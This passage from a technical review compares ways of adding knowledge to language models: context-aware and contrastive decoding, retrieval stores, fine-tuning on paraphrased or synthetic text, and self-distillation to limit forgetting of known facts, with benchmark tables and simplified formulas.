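Retrieved documents can also contradict each other. CAD treats them as a single block of text, so it can strengthen their joint influence but can't choose among them. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a test from invented company facts that no model could have memorized. Each question comes with a correct document, one with a false figure, one with an outdated figure, and some irrelevant ones. They first ask the model whether each document is sufficient to answer the question. At each token, their method then picks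 a document that seems sufficient and leads to a confident prediction, and contrasts it with one that does less well. It scored highest in 28 of 30 comparisons on this and other tests. Its sufficiency check resembles that of Joren and colleagues and has the same weakness, because an outdated document can look sufficient.

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods on 11 models with relevant, conflicting and irrelevant passages. It tested two relatives of CAD, but not CAD itself. COIECD is designed to detect conflicts and adjusts the next-word scores differently when it finds one. ACD is meant to resist irrelevant text, and mixes the predictions with and without the passage according to how uncertain each is. The table shows results for the instruction-tuned, 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. For relevant and conflicting passages, it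 gives the percentage of answers that match the passage. For irrelevant passages, it gives the percentage that match the model's answer without a passage.

| Method | Relevant | Conflicting | Irrelevant | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 81.4 | 59.9 | 43.8 | 61.7 |
| COIECD | 79.7 | 61.6 | 36.8 | 59.4 |
| ACD | 80.1 | 55.2 | 57.4 | 64.2 |
| Separate relevance and faithfulness checks | 76.8 | 57.2 | 49.2 | 61.1 |
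| Fine-tuning | 71.6 | 64.9 | 42.0 | 59.5 |

Every method that did better on conflicting passages did worse on irrelevant ones, and vice versa. Across all models, the average gain over ordinary decoding was close to zero on the two realistic datasets, one of search questions and one of fact-checking.

The methods looked far better on the third dataset, which uses single invented sentences, such as one giving Barack Obama a false birthplace. This was partly because the default prompt contained no instructions. A better prompt alone raised the share of GPT-4.1's answers that followed the false sentence from 25.7% to 95.6%. Hagström and colleagues therefore suspect that some methods only make up for poor prompting.

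They also measured accuracy against the real facts. A better prompt raised the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 (without instruction training) followed false sentences from 36.0% to 97.8%, but it lowered the model's share of true answers in the same cases from 52.2% to 2.4%.

### Keeping answers that the passage supports

Two methods from late 2026 try to avoid CAD's losses on ordinary passages. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first lets the model answer normally and keeps a short answer if its words appear in the passage. Otherwise, it has the model answer again from memory, without the passage. It then generates up to two replacements, one with CAD and the other by contrast with a prompt that tells the model to ignore the passage. It returns the first replacement that appears in the passage, skipping any that repeats the answer from memory when the passage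 favors a different one.

This protects correct answers that CAD would make wrong. Asked how many games in a row the University of Connecticut's women's basketball team had won, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 111, but CAD changed the answer to "two", apparently because the passage began by mentioning the school's two longest streaks. The new method kept 111 because it was in the passage. Of 24,639 correct first answers on ordinary passages, the new method turned only four into errors.

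*Two Views, Two Strengths* starts from the observation that CAD mixes two effects, because removing the passage also requires removing the instruction to use it. Lee and colleagues separated these effects by changing one part of the prompt at a time. Swapping in a passage from another question lowered the log-probability of the model's answer about 22 times as much as reversing the instruction did. But the instruction's effect was concentrated on altered passages, where it was needed. It was 59% smaller on original passages, while the passage's effect was only 31% smaller.

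An operator can therefore strengthen the instruction with little risk to ordinary answers. Factorized contrastive decoding does this by using one contrast for the instruction and another for the passage, with the first weighted twice as heavily. On ordinary passages, it made 3.7% of the correct answers wrong, compared with 7.1% for CAD.

The next table gives average scores for six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary passages support the true answer, while altered passages have been changed to support a false one. The last column gives the number of tokens the model processed relative to ordinary decoding.

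| Method | Altered passages | Ordinary passages | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| Instruction to answer only from the passage | 62.5 | 74.6 | 1.03 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 | 1.18 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | 67.4 | 75.5 | 3.1 |
| Accept or Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

Unlike CAD, both new methods improved on ordinary decoding with either kind of passage. However, the two papers share a lead author and the same runs of the older methods, so their results don't independently confirm each other. Accept or Repair also relies on matching words, which works for a name or a date but not for a long answer that paraphrases several sources.

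Neither method can recognize a false passage. In one of the successes listed in *Accept or Repair*, Qwen3-8B first gave the correct year of Ireland's independence, 1922, and the method changed it to 1971 because the altered passage gave that year. *Two Views, Two Strengths* therefore warns operators to check passages from sources they don't control before using its method.

### Contrasts between layers

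Some decoding methods use no passage. DoLa, from 2023, compares predictions from different layers of the same network. A model normally scores possible next words only after its last layer, but DoLa also applies this scoring step to an earlier layer and subtracts the earlier scores from the final ones. This favors words that became likely only in the later layers over words that were likely from the start. The idea is that later layers contribute more of the factual knowledge, so the difference should bring out facts that the weights already hold.

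However, DoLa may not work on many large models. In *Knowledge Injection Exists in MoE?*, Fang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the difference between layers exists in mixture-of-experts models. In these models, layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Some designs also have shared experts, which process every token.

The team measured how far each layer's prediction was from the final one. In LLaMA-MoE and Mixtral, which have no shared experts, the distance was large in the early layers and dropped sharply in the later ones, as in conventional models. In DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE, which have shared experts, the distance was small in every layer, so DoLa would have little to subtract. The paper calls the sharp drop "knowledge injection", although nothing enters from outside the model.

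Fang and colleagues also found that, in the later layers of all four models, the router chose different experts for true answers than for false ones. They produced the false answers with a prompt that pushed the model to get things wrong, so the pattern may not be the same for accidental errors. Their method contrasts the more reliable experts in the last layer with the less reliable ones, and it beat the alternatives on four datasets.

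### Decoding from an external store

kNN-LM, a method from 2020, brings in outside facts during decoding without adding text to the prompt. Before anyone asks a question, a program runs the model over a collection of documents. At each position it saves the vector with which the model represents the text so far, together with the token that actually came next. When the model later writes an answer, the program looks up the saved vectors closest to the current one and turns their next tokens into a second probability distribution. It then mixes the two:

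P = λ × P(store) + (1 − λ) × P(model)

In the example about the capital of Australia, the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 70.5%. If all the nearest entries continue with "Canberra" and λ is 0.25, the probability rises to 78%.

An operator can update the facts by changing the store, as with retrieval. But the store needs a vector for every token, so the hospital's documents would require two million vectors, compared with 5,000 for the passages in the retrieval pipeline. The program also has to search the store for each token it writes. Like CAD, the method reproduces whatever the documents contain, true or false.

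### What decoding methods cost

CAD runs the model twice for every token of the answer. The second prompt is short because it lacks the passage, so the model processed only 18% more tokens in total in the tests for Accept or Repair. Methods that keep a passage in every prompt need more computation. Factorized contrastive decoding, which has three such prompts, took 3.1 times as long as ordinary decoding.

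Another approach adds a fixed amount to the score of every token that occurs in the passage. It takes less computation because it doesn't need a second run. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried this on Mistral-7B in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*. Where the passage agreed with the model's memory, accuracy was 56.6%, compared with 48.2% for CAD. On NQ-Swap, which contains the kind of conflicts CAD was designed for, accuracy was only 36.1%, compared with 50.1% for CAD.

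All these methods need the model's scores for possible next tokens. Anyone who runs an open model has these scores, but Wang and colleagues point out that companies selling access to models such as GPT-4 often don't provide them. In practice, users of such models can write a clearer instruction and check the answer against the passage. *Accept or Repair* also tested this combination, by asking the model again with a stricter prompt instead of using a contrast. On average, this scored three points lower than the full method but higher than any of the older contrastive methods.

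## Fine-tuning against retrieval on the same facts: the Microsoft comparison

Context-aware decoding needs a passage for every question, while a fine-tuned model may be able to answer without one. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft study, tested retrieval and fine-tuning with the same documents and questions. It was among the first direct comparisons, and papers on training new facts into models still cite it. The final version appeared in November 2024 at EMNLP, a major language-processing conference.

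### The test

The team used three open models with seven billion parameters each: Mistral, Llama 2 and Orca 2, which is tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuning was unsupervised, with no questions or answers in the training data. It continued the models' original training on new text, with smaller changes to the weights at each step. For retrieval, the team used an embedding model to search the same text and added up to five passages to the prompt.

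Some of the questions came from the anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory sections of MMLU, and the source text was Wikipedia's coverage of those subjects. The other 910 questions concerned events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. For these, GPT-4 wrote four questions about each Wikipedia passage and picked the two most specific, which the team then checked by hand. Every question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on current events.

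| Model | Unaided | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with paraphrases | Fine-tuning and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 81.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 32.6 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 82.0 |

The gaps were smaller on the encyclopedic questions, but retrieval still improved on the unaided model in all 30 combinations of model, subject and prompt style, and it beat fine-tuning in 28. In anatomy, for example, Mistral scored 55.6% unaided, 57.0% after fine-tuning and 68.1% with retrieval.

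These retrieval scores are slightly inflated because each is the best of five settings, from one passage to five, and no setting was reliably best. In one chemistry test, Llama 2 scored from 28% to 38% depending on the number of passages, compared with 37% on its own. Choosing the best setting could explain a narrow win in chemistry, but not a 39-point gain on current events.

### Why retrieval won

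GPT-4 had written each current-events question from a passage in the collection, so the search had a specific passage to find. Once the search found it, the model using retrieval only had to recognize the answer, while the fine-tuned model had to recall the fact from the question alone. In practice, searches often fail to find the right passage, as in the medical study by Kim and colleagues.

Fine-tuning also made Llama 2 worse. Its accuracy dropped below chance, and its accuracy with retrieval fell from 58.5% to 32.6%, so it could no longer make good use of the passages it was given. Ovadia and colleagues suspect some catastrophic forgetting. They also point out that a model trained on raw text might need further instruction training before it can use what it has learned.

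### Why paraphrases helped

The team then had GPT-4 rewrite each current-events passage ten times and trained the models on the rewrites as well. Accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases for all three models. Even with ten paraphrases, Mistral gained 10.7 points over its unaided score, about a quarter of what retrieval added.

The training record suggests that plain repetition did so little because Mistral memorized the sentences without learning to use the facts in them. Its prediction error dropped sharply each time it began another pass through the same text, which is a sign of memorization. A model trained on "The mayor of Milltown is Ana Ruiz" may complete that sentence perfectly and still fail to answer which town Ana Ruiz governs, a failure known as the reversal curse. A paraphrase puts the names in another order and among other words, so the model has to learn the connection between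 them as well as the wording.

Paraphrasing doesn't always help, however. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that models trained on repetitions of the original text improved for about 20 exposures, then overfitted and got sharply worse. With nine paraphrases, they kept improving for about 40. This held only for models with at least seven billion parameters, and paraphrasing slightly harmed a model with one billion. On questions that required inference, processing more text in each training step prevented the decline almost as well as paraphrasing did.

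Ovadia and colleagues tested only small models, and only on multiple-choice questions. They scored each option by the probability the model gave it, so the models never wrote an answer and could not abstain. The results therefore don't show how often a fine-tuned model would state something false. For the encyclopedic questions, the models had probably seen the Wikipedia articles in their original training, so both methods were partly supplying facts the models had already learned. The study also left out supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on questions paired with their answers.

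### Supervised fine-tuning on new events

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, January 2026) added supervised fine-tuning to the comparison. The team used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 to write more than 10,000 multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, about events of 2024. Each question again had four options. All three models they tested predate those events.

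| Model | Unaided | Unsupervised fine-tuning | Retrieval | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

The first three columns of scores agree with the Microsoft study. Training on raw text helped a little, and retrieval more than doubled accuracy. But supervised fine-tuning beat retrieval by 13 to 16 points.

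That win should be discounted somewhat. DeepSeek and GPT-4 each wrote two questions for every 200-token piece of text. The team trained on DeepSeek's questions and tested on GPT-4's, so most test questions probably had training questions about the same few sentences. An operator with a fixed collection could get the same overlap by generating training questions about all of it. The training also added an output layer that can only choose among the answer options, and it gave the model thousands of examples of the task. The retrieval system used a model that had not been fine-tuned, with three examples in the prompt.

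Practice with the task may account for much of the gain. The team ran the same comparison on QASC, a set of school science questions with eight options. Supervised fine-tuning used only questions and answers, not the 17 million science sentences available for retrieval. It raised Mistral's accuracy from about 35% to about 80%, while retrieval reached roughly 60% to 64%. A fairer test would also train a model to answer from retrieved passages.

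### EntiGraph: writing about every pair of names

If ten paraphrases help, more text might close the gap with retrieval. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tested this on 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Paraphrasing them repeatedly soon stopped helping, because the paraphrases were too alike. Their method, EntiGraph, produces more varied text by having GPT-4 list the people, places and concepts in a document, then write about how each pair and each group of three are related in it. This produced 455 million tokens, or 350 for every token of the original.

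The team trained Llama 3 8B on this text twice, mixing in general text to limit forgetting. On 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the articles, its accuracy without any documents rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original articles alone made the model worse. Without any of this training, the model scored 60.4% with retrieval, so EntiGraph produced 80% of the gain from retrieval.

The trained model with retrieval scored 62.6%, the best result for Llama. In the Microsoft study, by contrast, fine-tuning had made retrieval less effective. The general text in the training mix may explain the difference. The search placed the right article among its top results for 99.6% of the questions, so the retrieval score depends mostly on how well an eight-billion-parameter model uses the text it is given. GPT-4 scored 86.1% when given the whole article.

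EntiGraph adds no facts that the articles don't contain or imply, so its success may seem surprising. The paper explains it with a simplified model in which training only memorizes relations that the text states directly. Suppose a book connects A with B in one chapter and B with C in another. A model trained on the book learns those two relations but not the one between A and C, while a generated passage about A and C states it outright. In the simplified model, each round picks a random pair and adds the relation if a chain of known relations connects the two. After t rounds, the share of all pairs that the model knows is roughly

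p + C × (1 − Σ_k μ_k (1 − a_k)^t)

Here p is the share that the source states directly and C is the further share that chains can supply. The pairs fall into groups, and μ_k is the weight of group k and a_k the chance that any one round adds a given pair from it. Pairs on many chains are added early and remote pairs are added late, so knowledge grows quickly at first, then more slowly, and then levels off. The curve fits the measured accuracies closely, although a formula with this many adjustable numbers could fit many curves.

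The study also tested for hallucination directly by asking models to summarize articles from memory. When asked for more detail, the model trained on the original articles made more false claims and added few main points. The EntiGraph model added more main points with only a small rise in false claims. Errors could still enter through the generated text. The team found none in a sample they checked by hand, but they warn that GPT-4 might invent relations when the source is as difficult as a research paper.

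*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) took the approach further on the same articles and questions. It trained an eight-billion-parameter model on a mix of generated documents and generated questions and answers, up to 700 million tokens. The model beat retrieval by 4.4% in relative terms, so if retrieval scored 60%, for example, the model would score 62.6%.

### Active Reading: the model chooses how to study

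In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, a study from Meta, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose what kind of training text to generate. Given a document, the model first proposes ways to study it, such as making a timeline of a historical period or a comparison with something familiar. It then applies each one to the document to produce the training text. In a version tailored to a test, the model first generates questions that might appear in a trivia contest.

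The team generated about four billion words with each method and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. The models had to write their answers instead of choosing from options. The 3,449 Wikipedia questions are obscure ones from SimpleQA, and the finance questions are about company filings.

| Training or prompt | Wikipedia questions | Finance questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Trained on the documents themselves | 15.9 | 10.5 |
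| Trained on paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Trained on generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, tailored to the test | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| Right document in the prompt, no training | 65.9 | 44.4 |

The benefit again seems to come from variety. The generated questions and answers covered slightly more of the tested facts than Active Reading did, but they were less varied.

Lin and colleagues use the last row to represent a retrieval system that always finds the right document, though they did not run one. They concede that their trained model still falls substantially short of retrieval. It matched the last row on the Wikipedia questions, but that score reflects a small model's reading ability. A 70-billion-parameter Llama given the right document answered 90.6% of them correctly. On the finance questions, many of which require calculation or reasoning, even the small model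 did far better when given the document.

Adding four or 16 times as many other articles to the documents behind the Wikipedia questions also lowered accuracy considerably. Those documents are about 0.1% of Wikipedia. The wrong answers were plausible. For example, when asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one partly trained model named Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in another year. In a later experiment, training with larger weight changes and much more general text restored the lost accuracy.

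The team then generated a trillion tokens from all six million Wikipedia articles and trained the model, now called WikiExpert, on eight trillion tokens, half of them general text. WikiExpert scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA test, compared with 7.3% for the original Llama. That is close to the 24.9% scored by DeepSeek-V3, a model more than 80 times its size, but far below the 66% that the same method reached on a small set of documents. WikiExpert also lost 8.6 points on a programming test and 5.8 on school mathematics.

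### RING: reciting a passage before answering

The models so far answered straight from memory. *RING* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to recite the relevant passage first and then answer from it, so it does its own retrieval without a search engine. *RING* adds a second expert to each layer to hold the new facts, with a router as in other mixture-of-experts models, and leaves the original weights in place.

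The facts came from 170,000 Chinese news articles from the summer of 2025, totalling 342 million tokens, which the team also translated into English. The new expert first trains on the articles, split into three-sentence pieces. The model then trains on 317,000 examples, each with a question, the right passage and the answer. Finally, the model attempts another 200,000 questions, and reinforcement learning strengthens the attempts that score highly. The score depends on the answer and on how closely the recited passage matches the real one. The process uses about three generated questions per article, far less new text than EntiGraph. The table compares accuracy on 10,000 other questions about the news.

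| Model and language | Unaided | Ordinary fine-tuning | RING | Best retrieval system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, English | 6.8 | 26.9 | 35.1 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 7.2 | 27.1 | 32.4 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, English | 7.3 | 28.8 | 41.2 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, Chinese | 7.7 | 31.8 | 37.9 | 39.8 |

RING beat the best retrieval system in only one of the four comparisons, and that result is uncertain. With every retrieval system, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one, which is odd because larger models are usually better at reading comprehension. The retrieval systems also used models that had not been trained on the half million practice questions.

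Xu and colleagues emphasize speed. With the smaller model in English, RING produced its first token after 0.4 seconds, while the best retrieval system took about four seconds. However, RING recites a passage of about 200 tokens before it answers, so the user waits longer than 0.4 seconds for the answer.

### Reinforcement learning when every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning struggles to teach a model new facts because it works by strengthening successful attempts. If a model has never learned who runs a company, all its attempts to name the person will probably fail, leaving nothing to strengthen. In *From Memorization to Absorption*, Hou, An and colleagues (2026) solve this with GRIN, a method that includes the right answer among the attempts. The model first writes simple questions and answers about every sentence of a document and is trained on them. It then reads whole documents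 and writes more varied questions with reference answers. In the last stage, it attempts each question eight times without the document, and GRIN adds the reference answer as a ninth attempt.

How strongly training pushes the model toward or away from an answer depends on how far the answer's score is above or below the group's average. Suppose all eight attempts are wrong but correctly formatted, earning 0.5 each, and the reference answer earns the full 2. The average is 0.67, so training pushes the model toward the reference answer with a weight of 1.33 and away from each failure with a weight of 0.17. Once all eight attempts are right, every score equals the average, so the push disappears.

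The team tested GRIN on Qwen3-4B with 776 documents about things the model didn't know and 252 in which they replaced facts it believed with invented ones. Self-Tuning, in the table, is an earlier method based on supervised fine-tuning. The last column gives the share of questions on which the model's old belief came back in at least one of five answers, so lower is better.

| Method | New: single facts | New: several facts at once | New: inference | Replaced: average | Replaced: old belief returns |
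|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 69.5 | 11.3 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 8.9 |
| Self-Tuning | 54.5 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 24.6 | 38.1 |
| GRIN | 52.5 | 21.2 | 31.7 | 43.7 | 24.1 |
| Right document in the prompt | 76.5 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 57.5 | 2.5 |

GRIN did better than Self-Tuning at using facts, but not at reciting them. Supervised training on GRIN's varied questions didn't produce the same gain, and neither did training the older methods for up to 50 passes. GRIN also beat retrieval on questions that need several facts, because the search returned only three passages and often missed some of the evidence. On single facts, retrieval was 17 points ahead, and the model returned to its old belief much less often with retrieval than with GRIN. The small model's reading ability again limits the comparison. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a larger commercial model, averaged 94% on the new facts with the documents in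 its prompt.

### What it costs to put facts in the weights

For EntiGraph, GPT-4 wrote about 99,000 tokens for every question in the test, and Llama trained on them twice. In the main Active Reading experiment, the team generated more than a million words per Wikipedia question and trained on up to three million tokens. The documents contain many more facts than the tests ask about, so the number of tokens per fact is lower, but retrieval needs no generated text. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so generating EntiGraph's 455 million tokens with it would cost about $18,000. For the same money, an operator could send it 2,000 tokens of retrieved passages with each of more than a million questions. Text from a cheaper model may work just as well, since Llama 8B learned slightly more from Active Reading text that it had written itself than from text by the 70-billion-parameter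 version.

An operator who answers a huge number of questions about a collection that rarely changes might still benefit from fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned model needs no search and processes shorter prompts.

When a document changes, a trained model needs new text and more training, which may damage other facts it had learned. The old version may also come back, as it did for a quarter of GRIN's replaced facts. When Xu and colleagues added articles in batches, RING's accuracy stayed above 30% after 100,000 articles, while that of full fine-tuning fell from about 27% to 12%. They nevertheless recommend RING only for fairly stable collections. Hou and colleagues tested a single round of updates, and they warn that for the largest models all those attempts could cost nearly as much as training from scratch.

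A user also has no passage to check. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that facts in a model's weights are hard to trace to their source. An operator who finds an error in the collection can delete the document from a search index, but can't easily remove what a model has learned from it. RING shows a passage with each answer, but the model generates it from its weights and, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, sometimes distorts it. A reader could mistake it for a quotation from a real article, so anyone who needs reliable citations would still have to look up the original.

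## What training on unknown facts does to the facts a model already knew

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it less accurate on facts it previously got right. An operator may not notice this. A hospital that trains a model on its new guidelines, for example, will test it on those guidelines, but probably not on the anatomy it could already describe.

### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

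Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that later work builds on, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked a version of Google's PaLM 2 short questions about facts from Wikipedia, such as where a place is or who founded an organization, repeating each question many times with different sample questions in the prompt. If the model's most probable answer was right every time, they classed the fact as highly known, and if it was right only some of the time, as maybe known. A fact was weakly known if the right answer appeared only when the model sampled answers at random, and unknown if it never appeared.

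The team then built training sets of equal size in which the share of unknown facts ranged from none to all. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the point of best accuracy on a separate set of questions, the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones had done little harm. They did most of their harm when training continued past that point. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% by the end of training.

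Across all the runs, accuracy rose linearly with the number of known examples the model had learned and fell linearly, at nearly the same rate, with the number of unknown ones it had learned. Stopping training early therefore protects the old facts, but it doesn't help an operator who wants the model to learn the new ones.

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that training a model on facts it has no basis for may teach it to state facts without a basis in general. Two results fit this explanation. Training on unknown facts about the locations of places also lowered accuracy on unrelated questions, such as who founded a company. When the team replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know", longer training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions that the model still answered.

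### The loss begins when the new facts go in

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models, mainly Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained the model on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other highly known facts of the same kinds, such as the capital of a state or the language of a book. These facts are mostly unrelated, so learning one does not require changing the model's answer about another.

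In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and leveled off once it had learned nearly all of them. Without the unknown facts in the training data, accuracy stayed at about 95% throughout, so the new facts caused the loss rather than fine-tuning itself.

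Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely, dropping from about 64% to 43% on the maybe-known ones. But on weakly known facts, training only on highly known facts cut accuracy from around 16% to below 5%, while the mixed training set left it near 14%. Leaving out new facts therefore protects the facts a model knows well, but not necessarily those it knows weakly.

The team also tried training only some of the weights. A language model's layers contain attention, which moves information between tokens, and feed-forward networks, which process each token separately. Earlier research suggests feed-forward networks hold much of the model's factual knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training.

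| Weights that training could change | New facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward networks only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Two of the three feed-forward matrices | 24.2 | 88.3 |
| The third feed-forward matrix | 8.6 | 91.8 |
| Attention only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers avoided most of the loss, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. In the intermediate settings, too, the more new facts a model learned, the more old ones it lost, whichever weights were trained. Freezing weights therefore suits a developer who wants to teach a model a format or a tone, but it is useless for knowledge injection. The paper is also inconsistent about how much to freeze. One appendix claims that old facts are protected only when training is limited to a single attention matrix, but a table in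 the next appendix shows that training the whole attention block works just as well.

### Self-distillation

To keep both old and new facts, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model restrains the later one. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy as the "teacher". They then trained the model on the full mix of known and unknown facts, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's probabilities:

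L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ L_distill(θ)

L_task is the ordinary training loss, which is low when the model gives the training answer a high probability. The penalty is

L_distill = average over tokens of τ² × KL( softmax(z_teacher / τ) ‖ softmax(z_model / τ) )

where z stands for the scores that each model gives to the possible next tokens, and KL is the KL divergence. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The temperature τ determines how much the less likely tokens count, and values below 1 reduce their influence. The team used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

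The model can still learn new facts under this penalty, even though the teacher gives them low probability. Consider a simplified case with one answer token and τ = 1, where the training data place an unfamiliar town in Greece, while the teacher gives Italy 50%, Spain 30% and Greece 20%. The total loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are halfway between the teacher's and 100% for Greece, which gives Greece 60%, Italy 25% and Spain 15%. The new answer always ends up with at least half the probability, making it the model's most likely answer, and Italy and Spain keep their ratio of five to three. Ordinary fine-tuning would keep pushing Greece toward 100%, with nothing to preserve that ratio.

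With self-distillation, accuracy on the held-out facts ended about two points below its peak, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without it. The team compared this with several ways of limiting changes to the weights, each at its best setting.

| Method | New facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Weight decay (shrinks all weights) | 90.9 | 80.4 |
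| Penalty for distance from the earlier weights | 94.9 | 80.9 |
| Extra penalty on weights that matter for known facts | 94.8 | 82.6 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |

Even LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, prevented less than half of the loss of old facts. Strengthening the weight penalties protected more of them, but only by stopping the model from learning new ones.

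In a related test, restricting the penalty to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position worked nearly as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, with a loss of about three points. Using 76 random tokens left the loss at about ten. A teacher copied before any training slowed learning and gave the worst accuracy on old facts. Among copies taken after the first pass, later ones protected old facts less.

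The results held for two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Ordinary fine-tuning left them at about 85% on the held-out facts, and self-distillation left them at about 95%. But both models are still small by current standards, and each fact in these tests was a short question with a one-phrase answer.

A test on more realistic data gave weaker evidence. The team fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers, in which facts appear only in passing. Accuracy on known facts rose at first and then fell, ending 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points below it with self-distillation. Compared with its starting point, however, accuracy ended only 2.6 points lower with ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of about six of the 229 test questions, and 3.1 points higher with self-distillation.

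Self-distillation also seems to protect mainly what resembles the training data. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) found that a similar penalty, applied only to answers about the new facts, reduced the average loss of general skills only from 28.1 points to 20.6. Applying it to the model's own earlier answers to general instructions reduced the loss to 2.4.

### Bergadena and Milan

Kaplan and colleagues then asked why new facts damage old ones. They invented places and randomly assigned each to a real country. Half of the experiments used names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena). The other half used random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Both halves used the same question, possible answers and training procedure.

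The model learned all the invented places in every run. Its accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points after it learned a million facts about places with realistic names. For example, a model that has learned that Bergadena is in Greece may wrongly place Milan there too. When random identifiers replaced the realistic names, the loss was between zero and four points at every scale from a thousand to a million facts. It made no difference whether the answers were real countries, invented ones or random codes.

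The team also made partly realistic names by replacing one or two pieces with fragments of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal vectors for each kind of name were to its vectors for real cities, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts, in points |
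|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic name, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic name, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss grew steadily with the similarity. The vectors for real places also moved during training, shifting by about 5% in every run while the model learned the question format. The shift then reached 11% with realistic names but stayed near 5% with random identifiers or with self-distillation.

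Some of the lost answers may have been good guesses rather than stored facts, which could explain part of this result. A model can often guess a country from the sound of a name, and training on thousands of Italian-sounding towns assigned to random countries would teach it not to. Random identifiers give no such hint, so training on them would not discourage this guessing.

### Why the damage depends on overlap

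Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified memory, in which one matrix stores every fact. Each subject has a vector k, its key, and each answer has a vector u. The matrix is the sum of their products, and the score of answer y for subject x comes from reading the matrix with the subject's key:

W = Σ u_answer k_subjectᵀ

score of y for x = u_y · W k_x

Real keys overlap, so each reading also picks up a little of the other facts. Reading with Milan's key would return only Milan's answer if all the keys were at right angles to each other.

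A training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" adds a new product to the same matrix:

ΔW = η (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. The next time someone asks about Milan, the score for Greece has changed by

η × [u_Greece · (u_Greece − ū)] × [k_Bergadena · k_Milan]

The first bracket doesn't involve Milan. The second is the overlap between the two keys, which determines how much of the change reaches Milan. Suppose training raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 6 points, while Italy leads Greece by 3 points for Milan and Italy's score doesn't change. With an overlap of 0.7, Greece gains 4.2 points for Milan and overtakes Italy. With an overlap of 0.1, it gains only 0.6 points, and the model still places Milan in Italy.

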